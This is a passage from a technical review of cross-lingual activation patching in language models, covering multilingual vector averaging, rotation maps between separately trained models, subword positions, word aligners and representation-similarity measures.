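If the model represents concepts independently of language, averaging across languages should preserve the concept, but that independence doesn't explain why the results improve. Dumas and colleagues attribute the improvement to a majority vote. The model may map a word to the wrong concept in one language, and the other four languages then outweigh the error.

Such errors could occur because the tokenizer splits a word so badly that the model doesn't assemble it properly, because the word is ambiguous, or because the examples before it distort its vector. Averaging over five languages changes the split, the word and the context at once, so the rise alone can't show which of these mattered.

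A control experiment rules out distortion by the examples as an explanation for the gain. The researchers averaged over five German-to-Italian prompts that contained different examples but ended in the same German word, and the probability of 书 did not rise. The control doesn't rule out errors caused by tokenization or by the ambiguity of the German word, because all five prompts end in *Buch*, split the same way, and averaging over them can't remove either problem.

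Tokenization noise may therefore still be a source of the improvement. One could test this by averaging over several artificial splits of one German word, as Kaplan and colleagues did with English words, or by repeating the five-language average only with concepts that are a single token in every source language. If the improvement disappeared in the second test, bad splits would be the likely cause.

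In that case, languages would have to be compared differently. A language whose key words are split awkwardly looks poorly aligned when it is the only source, but not when it is averaged with four others. Entanglement would be no more plausible, because the vectors must still share a part that survives averaging.

### Having the model define the patched concept

Dumas and colleagues looked only at the next token in their translation experiments, but they also had models write a whole definition of the patched concept. Each prompt lists words with their definitions and ends with a new word. The researchers patch the averaged vectors into the last subword of that new word at all layers. A separate language model then scores how similar the output is to definitions in BabelNet.

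With English, Chinese and French as target languages, the patched definitions were comparable to or better than those the model wrote when given the word itself. Averaging over several languages worked slightly better than using a single language. Vectors from translation prompts worked about as well as vectors from definition prompts, so what they contain isn't specific to translation. The method avoids the problem of matching first tokens, but a wrong definition can still get a high similarity score if it is related to the right one.

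### Between models with different tokenizers

Zhou and colleagues used the concept position in a harder test, patching between models trained on different languages. Each of these Goldfish models learned a single language from separate text and has its own tokenizer, 125 million parameters, 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. Nothing in their training makes two such models use the same coordinates, so a vector from the English model has to be converted before the German model can use it.

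The researchers fitted the conversion on about 5,000 pairs of translated sentences, keeping a fifth of them for testing. Each sentence contributed one vector per layer, a weighted average over its tokens, so the fit required no matching of tokens. Let $X$ hold the English vectors as rows and $Y$ those of the translations. For each layer, they looked for the matrix

$$W^\star = \underset{W^\top W = I}{\arg\min}\ \lVert XW - Y\rVert_F^2$$

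that brings the English vectors closest to their counterparts. The condition $W^\top W = I$ permits only rotations and reflections, so the map can turn the English space but can't stretch it. Zhou and colleagues then applied this map, without further fitting, to the vector at a country's last subword, and wrote the result into the other model at the target country, from layer $j$ to layer 12.

Pairing each of 30 countries with the 29 others gave 870 pairs for every target language. A patch counted as a success if it raised the log-probability of the source country's capital, which a random vector does about half the time. Rotated English vectors succeeded in 66% to 85% of pairs, depending on the target language. Vectors from the target model itself, the within-language ceiling, succeeded in 76% to 98%.

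"Success" here is a low bar. The probability of Paris may rise from a tiny value to a slightly larger one while Tokyo remains the answer, so 85% is not the share of answers that changed to the source's capital. The researchers also chose the starting layer separately for each target language, to suit both the rotated patch and the ceiling. German had the 85%. In a second experiment between English and German, which fixed the start at layer 2, the rate for capitals was 79.7%:

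| Relation | Pairs | Within-language ceiling | Rotated vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 870 | 97.6% | 79.7% |
| City to country | 870 | 96.2% | 74.7% |
| Country to continent | 398 | 87.9% | 53.3% |
| Landmark to city | 450 | 76.7% | 60.7% |
| Work to author | 132 | 54.5% | 47.0% |
| Work to composer | 56 | 75.0% | 78.6% |
| Invention to inventor | 56 | 55.4% | 69.6% |

The ceiling is much lower for works and their authors than for capitals. Some titles, such as *Die Zauberflöte* (*The Magic Flute*), run to several words, and their last subword may not represent the whole title well. The small models may also not have learned who wrote each work. The 47.0% for authors is therefore weak evidence of how much the two languages have in common, because patches within one language hardly do better. For composers and inventors, the rotated vector scores above the ceiling, but with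 only 56 pairs the error margins overlap.

Word order may also affect the rates. A country's vector may contain its capital in any of these languages, among other facts about the country. But "the capital of" comes before the country only in the European prompts, so only their vectors can reflect which fact the prompt asks for. An English source could therefore help more than a Japanese one, and patches from English could exceed the ceiling for Japanese.

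Zhou and colleagues first patched the last token at a single layer, which failed. Within one model, the patch raised the log-probability of the source's capital by about 0.07 nat, multiplying the probability by only 1.07. They attribute the failure to both the patch's position and its restriction to one layer, but they then changed both together, so we can't tell from the comparison which mattered. Extending the last-token patch to the top layer wouldn't settle this, because it would replace the output. A single-layer patch at the country's name would be more informative, because if it worked, the position would have been the problem.

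### What happens during training

In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) applied Dumas's method to 26 checkpoints (copies saved at different stages of training) of the 1.7-billion-parameter EuroLLM. They used 256 pairs of concepts, all nouns, and patched from layer 10 upwards. When patching started later than about layer 14, the model no longer reliably produced the source concept.

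Their averages exclude English and both languages of the target prompt, which avoids the problem of the Chinese source word. For a French-to-English target prompt, they averaged over all 42 ordered pairs of seven other languages. The model then has to express the concept built from those languages as an English word, and the score is the share of outputs that match the expected word in full.

For most target languages and checkpoints, patching was about as accurate as the model's ordinary translation of the same concept, or more accurate. The researchers conclude that shared concept representations appear early in training. The output language mattered more than the input language. English gained most from patching, then Chinese, then Russian, which has the smallest share of the training data of the three. The input language mattered less than in ordinary translation, which makes sense if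 the patch replaces most of what the model derived from the input word.

They also patched from prompts that just repeat an English word, which involves no averaging. For Chinese and Russian output, this did about as well as or worse than using the mean over many language pairs, while for English output it did best at first. Transfer between languages therefore doesn't require averaging.

Native speakers then examined the outputs and found that some of the apparent gains came from resolving ambiguous words and copying less, rather than from better translation. French *avocat* means both "lawyer" and "avocado". The unpatched model answered "avocado", while the patched one gave the expected "attorney". Other languages have separate words for the two, so an average over them contains only the intended sense. The patched model also stopped copying words that look the same in both languages. It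 translated French *tour* as "tower", where the unpatched model had answered "tour". In both cases accuracy rises because the patch supplies information that the French word alone doesn't provide, so a researcher who looks only at the score would attribute too much of the gain to the shared representation.

Failures can also be misleading, because an exact-match score gives zero to a patch that moves only some of the meaning. More of the wrong answers were partly right, such as "dress" for "skirt" or "drink" for "liquor", than entirely wrong.

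For the rarest concepts, patching into French-to-English and Spanish-to-English prompts produced more errors than not patching. Körner and colleagues attribute this to poorly aligned representations of rare concepts and to how well the model already translates from these languages without patching. Rare words also tend to have more subwords, so the errors could also arise partly because the model combines those subwords poorly at the concept position.

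### What the patch leaves in the target prompt

The patch overwrites the vector at only the last subword of the target's word. Suppose the tokenizer splits Estonian *seelik* ("skirt") into *see* and *lik*. The patch replaces the vector at *lik*, but *see* keeps its own vector, and every later position can still attend to it. Kaplan and colleagues found that the last subword's attention to the earlier ones falls by up to 90% after the first few layers, but they didn't measure how much later words attend to those earlier subwords. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* identifies heads that copy text token by token, and these might attend to the earlier subwords in order to copy them.

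More information about the target prompt's original word remains at the token positions after the patched one. If the patch starts at layer 10, the ten earlier layers may already have copied information about that word to the closing quotation mark and the name of the output language.

Körner and colleagues found a sign of such remnants when the source and target prompts used the same two languages and differed only in their words. Patching then produced the source concept about as accurately as ordinary translation, or less accurately, particularly for languages with little training data. They suggest that the patch doesn't entirely overwrite information from the target prompt. A single source prompt may also supply a noisier vector than an average over many language pairs. If remnants are the cause, the patch will be less effective in languages whose words have more pieces, and those languages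 will seem to share less than they do.

### When the last piece is an ending

In Finnish, "The capital of France is" begins with *Ranskan*, the name *Ranska* plus the genitive ending *-n*. If the tokenizer splits off the ending, the concept position is the token *n*. Its vector may contain all of "France" and the information that the word is genitive, or it may contain very little of "France".

In English, the last piece of a split word sometimes represents the whole word, but not always. Kaplan and colleagues split words such as "eating" into *eat* and *ing* and could recover the full word from the suffix's vector in 85% of cases. When Busigin and Pinter split "advanced" into *advance* and *d*, the model predicted *raft* and *iet* as the next token, as if *d* were the start of "draft" or "diet". With the split *ad* and *vanced*, it continued sensibly with words like "technology".

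There is less evidence for languages with rich inflection. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026) notes that the case systems of Ukrainian, Polish, Russian and Czech may lead to more fragmented words. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that early layers assemble such fragments, notably in Arabic, and that further training improved the assembly in Arabic and German. Kaplan and colleagues tested the position more directly by giving Llama 2 7B new vocabulary entries for split Arabic words, derived from the vectors at their last subwords. On those words, the model predicted the next token correctly 41.4% of the time, compared with 41.3% with the original tokens. The last-subword position can therefore work well in Arabic, although the test excluded words that the model couldn't repeat from the vector.

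The patching experiments between languages have mostly avoided key words with case endings. Dumas's and Körner's prompts quote words in their dictionary form, and Zhou's put "of" in a separate word or particle. Their success therefore doesn't show that patching at the last subword would work as well for *Ranskan*. A researcher working with inflected words could first patch between two Finnish prompts, once at the end of the stem and once at the ending. If only the stem patch works, a failed patch from the ending into English isn't evidence for or against shared representations.

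### Scoring the answer by its first token

Matching subwords is also a problem at the output. Zhou and colleagues score only the first subword of the capital's name, and Dumas and colleagues also score only first tokens. Dumas and colleagues exclude pairs of concepts whose translations share a first token, so "book" can't be counted as "lemon". But an unrelated third word that starts with the right token still counts as a success. Körner and colleagues give the example of "organ" and "organizer", which may start with the same token.

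This inflates scores most where first tokens are short, because a single letter or the first byte of a Chinese character can begin many words, whereas a whole-word token identifies the answer. A patch that makes a short token more probable may have transferred much less than the concept.

In related languages, a model can also get the first token right by copying it from the source word. In *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) asked a model to translate German *irrtümlich* ("mistaken") into French. It copied *irr* and produced *irréparable* instead of the correct *erroné*. Had the correct French word also begun with *irr*, a first-token score would have counted this as a translation. Languages with similar spelling can therefore seem to share concepts when they only share pieces of words. Requiring distinct first tokens reduces this risk but narrows the sample,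 and the paper gives this requirement as one reason earlier studies concentrated on simple, frequent nouns.

Comparing whole words avoids these errors but introduces others. In *When Meanings Meet*, the dataset's answer for French *femme* is "wife", so "woman" counts as wrong. Körner and colleagues tried to add synonyms from BabelNet, but the lists were too broad and included street names for LSD under "acid". They also limited each answer to five tokens, so a word that the tokenizer splits into six can never count as correct.

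## Aligning sentences word by word

Patching at one key word doesn't show whether other words, such as "capital" and "of", also have vectors interchangeable with those of their Chinese translations. To test this, or to work with natural sentences instead of a template, a researcher needs to match every word with its translation. A list of these matches is called a word alignment. Anyone who speaks both languages can write one for a short template, but for thousands of sentences researchers use a program called a word aligner.

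No published study appears to have chosen its patch positions with an aligner. *RomanLens* (2025), a study of whether models internally spell other scripts in Latin letters, patches at the word to be translated, whose position the prompt template fixes. Ravisankar and colleagues chose multiple-choice questions partly so that the key positions would match without an aligner. Zhou and colleagues did run an aligner, but only to compare vectors. We therefore have to infer how alignment errors affect patching from the error rates and from how a left-to-right model processes text.

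### How SimAlign links words

Jalili Sabet, Dufter and colleagues (2020), in *SimAlign*, built an aligner that needs no translated text for training. It relies on a multilingual encoder, a model that reads a sentence in both directions and produces a vector for each token. It works in four steps:

1. Run each sentence through the encoder separately and take the vectors from a middle layer. For the encoder mBERT, layer 8 of 12 worked best.
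2. Average the vectors of each word's subwords. (The program can also link subwords directly, and then counts two words as linked if any of their subwords are.)
3. Compute the similarity $S_{ij}$ between every word $i$ of one sentence and every word $j$ of the other.
4. Link $i$ and $j$ if each is the other's most similar word:

$$i = \arg\max_{l} S_{lj} \quad \text{and} \quad j = \arg\max_{l} S_{il}$$

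With invented similarities, the matrix for the capital of France might look like this:

| | 法国 (France) | 的 (of) | 首都 (capital) | 是 (is) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| capital | 0.40 | 0.30 | **0.85** | 0.30 |
| of | 0.35 | **0.60** | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| France | **0.90** | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| is | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | **0.70** |

The bold pairs are mutual best matches. "The" is most similar to 的, but 的 is more similar to "of", so "The" stays unlinked.

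This rule, called Argmax, gives each word at most one link. A variant called Itermax applies the rule again after setting the similarity to zero for pairs where both words already have a link and reducing it for pairs where only one does. In the example, "The" is the only word left over, so another pass links it to 的 however low their similarity is. Itermax finds more of the true links but also more false ones. An optional filter removes links between words that are about equally similar to all the words in the other sentence.

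Another option favours words in similar relative positions by multiplying each similarity by $1 - \kappa\,(i/l_e - j/l_f)^2$, where $l_e$ and $l_f$ are the sentence lengths. "France" is the fourth word of five and 法国 the first of four, so with the default $\kappa = 0.5$ their similarity falls from 0.90 to 0.76. The two words are still linked here, but the correction penalises matching words that the two languages order differently.

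### How often aligners are wrong

To test an aligner, annotators mark the links in a set of translated sentences as sure or merely possible. If $A$ is the aligner's set of links, $S$ the sure ones, and $P$ the possible ones (including the sure ones), the alignment error rate is

$$\mathrm{AER} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap S| + |A \cap P|}{|A| + |S|}$$

It is zero if the aligner finds every sure link and adds none that the annotators ruled out. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniAlign*, compared their new aligner with older ones on sentences paired with English:

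| Language | SimAlign | OmniAlign | BinaryAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 7.5% | 2.7% | 1.9% |
| Spanish | 14.2% | 10.7% | – |
| German | 16.6% | 11.0% | 7.8% |
| Chinese | 21.6% | 8.5% | 4.8% |
| Japanese | 46.6% | 29.6% | 14.3% |

BinaryAlign, from 2024, is the most accurate, but it requires human-made links and a separate model for each language pair. It also performs poorly on long texts. When Yang and colleagues joined five Chinese sentences into one text, its error rate rose to 22.8%, while OmniAlign's stayed at 8.6%. OmniAlign uses one model for eleven languages and works on some language pairs it wasn't trained on, with error rates of 4.5% for Dutch and 19.1% for Hungarian.

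For patching, it matters whether an aligner adds wrong links or misses right ones. Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich (2026), in *Scaling Unsupervised Word Alignment to Documents via Structural Constraints*, ran SimAlign's method on a newer encoder, LaBSE. On their development sentences, 97% of the aligner's English–French links were correct, and it found 95% of the sure links. For English–Japanese, 76% of its links were correct, and it found only 44% of the sure links. A researcher who patched every linked word would replace nearly all the matchable words in a French sentence but fewer than half of those in a Japanese one. The Japanese run would keep more of its own content, so patching would change its answer less, even if the model represented both languages in the same way. Asking a chat model for the links doesn't solve this, since GPT-5.4-mini, given one worked example, had an error rate of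 18.5% for French and 62.8% for Japanese.

Aligners match nouns and names more reliably than these averages suggest. Ebing, Goldschmied and Glavaš (*TransAlign*, 2025) built an aligner from the encoder of a translation model and scored it with and without stopwords, such as articles and prepositions. Excluding stopwords lowered the error rate from 18.8% to 10.6% for English–Chinese and from 43.2% to 36.5% for English–Japanese. Some of the errors on stopwords arise because annotation guidelines differ on how to treat an article that has no counterpart in the other language.

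### From links to a position map

An aligner returns pairs of words, while a patch needs pairs of tokens, and the aligner's tokenizer is usually not the patched model's. The researcher therefore has to pick one of the patched model's tokens for each word, usually the one that contains its last character. With the Qwen tokenization of the Chinese prompt (法国, 的, 首, 都是), the links become:

| English word | Chinese word | Token to overwrite |
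|---|---|---|
| The | none | none |
| capital | 首都 | 都是 |
| of | 的 | 的 |
| France | 法国 | 法国 |
| is | 是 | 都是 |

The English vectors for "capital" and "is" compete for the single token 都是, and the simplest solution is to write only the one under study. But 都是 is also the last token of the prompt, where a patch in a late layer replaces the output for any pair of prompts. A researcher who copies every aligned word without checking for this will find excellent transfer between any two languages. In this example, the researcher has to leave out both "capital" and "is" in late layers, or reword the prompt so that the tokenizer separates them.

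One word can also correspond to several. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the English "ended in failure" corresponds to the Chinese 没有成功 ("did not succeed"). A version of their aligner that skipped an early stage of training linked "failure" only to 成功 ("succeed"). If a researcher writes the vector for "failure" at 成功, 没有 ("did not") still precedes it, and the patched sentence may mean "did not fail". Writing the vector at both words removes the negation but inserts the concept twice. Neither choice is clearly right, so both are worth testing within one language, where the correct answer is known.

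*AlignFreeze* (2025), which uses aligned words to retrain multilingual models, kept only one-to-one links. In a patching experiment, this filter would remove many of the words that the two languages express differently. The remaining words are the most likely to transfer, so the languages would seem to have more in common than they do.

A smaller problem is that an unlinked target word keeps its own vector, which later tokens can still attend to. Overwriting that vector with an average vector would remove the information, but it would also be a second intervention with its own effects.

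Reordering needs no extra step, since the researcher copies each vector to the position of its matching token. Some models add a code for the token's position to its initial vector, so a vector for "France" copied from fourth position to first may still encode the fourth position. In models with rotary position encoding, attention computes positions anew in each layer, so it uses the copied vector's new position. In both kinds of model, the vector retains information from the words before it in the source prompt.

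### When similar vectors choose the test words

SimAlign links two words because a multilingual encoder gives them similar vectors. If a researcher then measures the similarity of those words in the same encoder, a high result is partly guaranteed, because SimAlign has already excluded dissimilar pairs.

Aligning with one model and patching another weakens the circularity but doesn't remove it, because words that are rare or badly split in one model's training data are often rare in another's. Suppose a model has interchangeable vectors for 60 of 100 words. If the aligner links 54 of those 60 but only 20 of the other 40, patches at linked words will succeed in 54 of 74 cases, or 73%, compared with 60% if every word were tested. Each patch is still a fair test of its word, since an aligner can't make a patch work, but the aligner biases which words get tested.

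Alignment quality depends on the encoder. Wastl and colleagues got their best alignments from LaBSE, although it is older and smaller than some of the alternatives, and they suspect this is because its developers trained it on translation pairs. This kind of aligner works better the more similarly its encoder represents different languages, and that similarity is the property the researcher hopes to test in another model.

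Statistical aligners avoid the problem because they infer links from how often words occur together in translated sentences, without any shared vectors. *Multilingual Transformer Encoders* (2022) describes an earlier study that took its word pairs from such an aligner and compared their vectors in mBERT with those of random pairs. In *Crowdsourcing Piedmontese to Test LLMs on Non-Standard Orthography* (2026), the statistical aligner eflomal did better than SimAlign on Piedmontese, a regional language of Italy that SimAlign's encoder had not been trained on. For distant languages with more data, however, statistical aligners are less accurate. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, the statistical aligner GIZA++ had a lower error rate than SimAlign for French (5.9%) but a much higher one for Chinese (35.1%). For a few dozen prompts, I would link the words by hand.

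### What the model has read by the time it reaches a word

Even a perfect alignment pairs vectors computed from different text. The aligner's encoder reads in both directions, so each of its vectors can reflect the whole sentence. In the patched model, a vector can reflect only the text up to its token. The vector at "France" can reflect that the prompt concerns a capital, but the vector at 法国 can't reflect which fact the prompt is about, because 法国 opens the Chinese prompt.

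Patching from "France" in the English sentence to 日本 (Japan) in 日本的首都是 ("Japan's capital is") gives the model the capital relation twice, because the words after 日本 also specify it. If the English run had already begun to retrieve "Paris" at "France", the patch carries that partial retrieval into the Chinese run. The within-language patch from 法国 (France) to 日本, which serves as the ceiling, lacks this advantage. The English patch could therefore match or beat the ceiling even if the model represents the country somewhat differently in the two languages.

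In the other direction, the researcher replaces the vector for "Japan" in "The capital of Japan is" with the one for 法国. "Capital" and "of" keep their vectors, so the last token can still get the relation from them. After a patch at one early layer, later layers at the country's position can still attend to "capital of" and combine it with France. If the patch covers every layer from there to the top, all the vectors at that position come from a run in which the relation had not yet appeared, so the model can only combine country and relation at "is". If it normally starts combining them at the country's position, the Chinese vector will fall short of the English ceiling, even though it may represent France in the same way.

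| Patch | Can the source vector contain the relation? | Can the ceiling's vector? | Effect of word order on the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | yes | no | seems more shared |
| Chinese to English | no | yes | seems less shared |
| English to German | yes | yes | little |
| Chinese to Japanese | no | no | little |

Word order alone could make English vectors work better in Chinese than Chinese vectors do in English. A researcher who patched in both directions might mistake this difference for evidence that the model "thinks in English". Zhou and colleagues patched only from English, with the same relation in both prompts, so their Japanese and Chinese results may be biased upward. Nobody has measured the size of this bias.

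The bias can reverse if the two prompts are about different facts. Suppose the English source prompt is still about the capital of France, while the Chinese target prompt is about Japan's official language. An answer of 法语 (French) would show that the country transferred. If the English vector also contains "capital", it may push the model towards 巴黎 (Paris), and a researcher who counts only 法语 will record a failure.

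Aligned words can also differ in what follows them. *Separating Syntax from Language* decoded the middle layers of Llama 3 while it translated "the red apple". These layers favoured the English word "apple" when the output language was French, which puts the noun first, and "red" when it was German. So a vector contains a prediction of the next word in the order of its own language. Since "France" is followed by "is" but 法国 is followed by 的, part of what the patch copies may be useless in its new position.

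The nearest published experiment on word order patches activations between sentences in the same language. In *Lost in Reordering*, Nhayakkat, Verma and colleagues (2026) shuffled groups of words within the sentences of maths problems in Hindi and Malayalam, which have fairly free word order. The problems kept their meaning, but Gemma 2 9B's accuracy fell from 76% to 62% in Hindi and from 77% to 62% in Malayalam. The researchers then took 65 Hindi and 67 Malayalam problems that the model solved only in the original order, and copied vectors from the original into the reordered version, one category of words at a time. This restored some of the correct answers, mostly with patches between layers 5 and 25. Patching expressions that join a quantity to the thing counted restored answers at the highest rate.

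Both versions used the same words in the same language, so the difference in word order evidently changed the vectors in ways that affected the answer. A patch between English and Japanese could fail for the same reason. The restoration rates are harder to interpret, because a vector from a run that was going to produce the right answer may already contain part of that answer.

### Prompts that separate the country from the relation

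English can put the country first as well. "France's capital is" matches 法国的首都是 word for word and in the same order, so replacing "The capital of France is" with it removes most of the problem. To measure how much the relation contributes, a researcher can use prompts that differ in one word before the country:

| | Relation not yet mentioned | Relation already mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| English | Speaking of countries, France's capital is | Speaking of capitals, France's capital is |
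| Chinese | 说到国家，法国的首都是 | 说到首都，法国的首都是 |

All four serve as sources for the same Chinese target about Japan. If the English vectors work better after "capitals" than after "countries", the ones after "capitals" contain the relation as well as the country. The comparison between the languages should then use the left-hand column, where neither vector can contain the relation. Repeating the experiment with an English target shows whether the disadvantage of Chinese vectors disappears once they too have "capital" in their left context. The opening words also keep the country away from the start of the prompt, where many models produce an unusually large vector for any token.

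"Speaking of capitals" is a weaker cue than "the capital of", so a null result wouldn't be conclusive. Another test keeps the usual English order but changes the relation, patching from "The currency of France is" into the Chinese prompt about capitals. If this raises the probability of 巴黎 as much as "The capital of France is" does, the model is using only the country.

### How similar are aligned words?

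Zhou and colleagues used SimAlign to compare the vectors of their separately trained models, one for each of nine languages. Their measure was linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let the rows of $X$ be one model's vectors for a set of items and the rows of $Y$ the other model's vectors for their translations, with each column shifted to have mean zero. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F \,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

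The value is high if items that are close together in one model are also close together in the other. It is 1 if one set of vectors is a rotated and uniformly rescaled copy of the other. The researchers computed it for three kinds of item: single words linked by SimAlign, sentences represented by the mean of their token vectors, and sentences represented by a mean that gives later tokens more weight. As a baseline, they shuffled one side so that the items were no longer translations. The averages for the last layer, over 36 language pairs and four collections of text, were:

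| Item | Translations | Shuffled | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned words | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 12 |
| Sentence means | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 4.7 |
| Position-weighted means | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.58 | 4.2 |

The scores of 0.36 and 0.76 do not establish that models share the meanings of sentences more than those of words. The baselines differ, and aligned words rank last by difference from the baseline but first by ratio to it. CKA also tends to be above zero for unrelated data when there are few items and many dimensions, and any text has far fewer sentences than words.

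Word vectors also differ from sentence means, because averaging over a sentence cancels much of what is specific to single tokens, such as the prediction of the next word. Wrong alignment links lower the similarity for words but can't affect the sentence means. At two aligned words, the models may have processed different parts of the sentence, while by the final token both have processed all of it. This may be why giving more weight to later tokens raises the similarity. The position-weighted similarity is also lower for languages with less similar grammar (a rank correlation of −0.64 with syntactic distance), although grammatical distance is correlated with other differences between languages.

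These values don't show that one model could use the other's vectors. CKA ignores rotation, so it is 0.71 for the final-layer sentence vectors whether or not the researchers first rotate one model's space to fit the other's. A search for the most similar vector finds the correct translation 0.2% of the time without the rotation and 88.7% of the time with it. In the patching experiments, unrotated English vectors raised the probability of the right capital less often than expected by chance.

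## Combining the subwords of a word

Zhou and colleagues compared aligned words by representing each word as the mean of its subwords' vectors, since a word could be one token in one language and several in another. The mean works for measuring similarity because the model doesn't have to process it. But patching writes a vector back into a run, where later layers process it, so a vector that works for measuring similarity may work poorly as a patch.

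Suppose a tokenizer keeps English "squirrel" whole and splits German *Eichhörnchen* into *Eich*, *hörn* and *chen*. A patch from German into English has three vectors for one position, and a patch from English into German has one vector for three positions. The researcher can follow one of these rules:

| Rule | German into English | English into German |
|---|---|---|
| Last subword | Copy the vector at *chen* | Overwrite *chen*, leave the rest |
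| First subword | Copy the vector at *Eich* | Overwrite *Eich*, leave the rest |
| Mean | Copy the average of the three vectors | The average of one vector is that vector, so the rule doesn't determine where it goes |
| In order | Copy *Eich*, drop the other two | Overwrite *Eich*, fill the other two with padding |
| Every subword | Impossible without combining the three | Write the vector for "squirrel" at all three |

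The first subword is a poor source because at *Eich* the word could still be *Eiche* ("oak"), so the vector there can't represent a squirrel. Copying in order has the same problem if the researcher counts from the left, because truncation then discards *chen*, which counting from the right would keep. Padding is also risky because the model rarely or never encounters a vector of zeros, or one from a padding token, in the middle of a word during training.

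Copying in order works better when both words have the same number of subwords. If French *écureuil* also has three subwords, its vectors can replace all three German ones, leaving no German subwords for later tokens to attend to. The French and German subwords don't need to match in meaning, because the three French vectors come from the same run and together represent one word.

### Where the pieces become a word

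The case for the last subword depends on how models assemble words. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) looked for traces of this process in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They trained simple classifiers to recover, from the vector at one position, the token there and those before it. At the last subword of a split English word, accuracy fell sharply in the early layers, both for the preceding tokens and for the subword itself. Names of several tokens, such as "Star Wars", showed the same drop at their last token but not at earlier ones, such as "Star".

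Feucht and colleagues think that a representation of the whole word replaces the information about its pieces. The drop alone doesn't prove this, and it is not a reliable sign for individual words. When they used the drop to find the units of meaning in Wikipedia articles, they recovered fewer than 2% of the split words with Llama 2.

Kaplan and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They asked Llama 2 7B for the capitals of countries whose names are normally one token. Accuracy was 95% with the names whole and 88% with them split in two. When they removed the MLP outputs at the last subword that matched the country's name, which they found in about 5% of layers, accuracy on the split names fell to 41%. Removing the same number of random MLP outputs lowered it only to 74%. The model evidently uses the name assembled at the last subword to find the capital.

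How early the last subword can stand for the word depends on the model and on the number of pieces. In the patches between artificially split English words by Busigin and Pinter, these are the first layers, counting from zero, at which copying the last subword's vector moved the model at least 80% of the way towards the copied word:

| Model | Layers in total | Two subwords | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
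| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| OPT 1.3B | 24 | 7 | 10 | 11 |
| BLOOM 7B | 30 | 5 | 10 | 17 |

BLOOM is a multilingual model, and its last subword doesn't reach this threshold for a four-piece word until more than halfway through the network. A patch at layer 10 would transfer most of a three-piece word but much less of a four-piece one. In Llama 2 or Gemma 2, layer 10 would be late enough for both. Researchers therefore can't assume that a starting layer from a study of one model is safe for another. The layers in the table may also be too early for rare words that are always split, because the experiment only includes words that the tokenizer can represent as one token.

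The last subword's vector may also stop representing the whole word well in later layers. When Kaplan and colleagues split single-token words at random, the last vector in Llama 2 7B matched the original word's vocabulary entry most often at layer 15, in more than 80% of cases, and less often after that. They suggest that the vector begins to represent the prediction of the next token. But this test compares the vectors with the model's input vectors, and vectors from later layers may simply resemble those less. A patch copies a vector into the layer it came from, so this decline doesn't necessarily mean that a patch in a later layer will fail.

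A word's earlier subwords affect the assembled word only up to a certain layer. Busigin and Pinter found that, in models with rotary position encoding such as Llama 2, overwriting the first subword has little effect after the first two or three layers. In models that learn a fixed code for each position, it has an effect until layer 5 to 8. If Llama 2 treats German the same way, patching "squirrel" into *Eich* at layer 10 would barely change the German word at *chen*.

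The middle subwords also pass information along. When Busigin and Pinter corrupted all of them at layer 2, the last subword's vector became less similar to the whole word, by 9% for words with three subwords and 21% for words with five. A patch restricted to the first few layers should therefore replace the whole span.

*Defragmenting Language Models* (Mehta, Subramani et al., 2026) reports the same gradual assembly in several languages, including English and Gujarati. In one example, the tokenizer splits the name "Layla" into *L*, *ay* and *la*. "Lay" can be decoded at *ay* in the first layer, and the full name at *la* in the fifth. The vector at *hörn* may likewise represent "Eichhörn", which isn't a word and has no English counterpart.

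### Reading an average and writing it back

Averaging the subwords therefore mixes a vector for the whole word with vectors for its beginnings. It also changes the length of the result. Take two subwords with the vectors $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 4)$, whose lengths are 3 and 4. Their mean is

$$\frac{(3,0)+(0,4)}{2} = (1.5,\ 2), \qquad \sqrt{1.5^2+2^2} = 2.5$$

so it is shorter than either. In general, a mean is never longer than the average of the lengths, and it reaches that average only if all the vectors point in the same direction. Words with several dissimilar subwords thus tend to get shorter vectors than single-token words.

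This often doesn't matter for reading, because cosine similarity, the most common measure, depends only on direction. The mean has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the first vector and 0.8 with the second, and multiplying the mean by any positive number changes neither value. Researchers disagree on which vector to read. Zhou and colleagues average the subwords, while *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), which trains classifiers to recover words and their inflections, uses the last subword and cites Kaplan's and Feucht's results as the reason. Either choice is defensible if the researcher applies it to all languages, although the mean will contain more information about the spelling of words with many subwords.

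Writing the mean back is riskier because a shorter vector changes direction more easily in the layers after the patch. Most current models rescale a vector before each attention or MLP step, so its length doesn't affect that step's input, but they add the step's output to the original, unscaled vector. An output of length 1 at right angles to the vector turns a vector of length 4 by 14 degrees and one of length 2.5 by 22 degrees. Multiplying the mean by 1.4 gives $(2.1, 2.8)$, which has length 3.5, the average of the two original lengths. If the researcher also overwrites the position in every later layer, the model's additions there don't accumulate, and the length matters much less.

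Rescaling the average doesn't correct its direction, which may be one that no actual word produces. Dumas and colleagues also wrote averages back into the model, but they averaged the vectors at the last subwords of a word's translations. Each of those vectors could represent the whole word, so averaging them reinforced what they had in common. An average over *Eich*, *hörn* and *chen* includes only one vector that can reflect the whole word, the one at *chen*, and reduces it to a third of its strength.

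Kaplan and colleagues compared both kinds of vector in their test with new vocabulary entries for split words. They derived the entries either from the last subword's vector or from the average of the subwords' existing entries, and then trained them briefly. Across all tokens, the model predicted the next one correctly this often:

| Text | Original tokens | Entries from averages | Entries from last subwords |
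|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 52.2% | 47.3% | 51.9% |
| Biomedical abstracts | 51.7% | 47.9% | 51.1% |
| Arabic Wikipedia | 53.5% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

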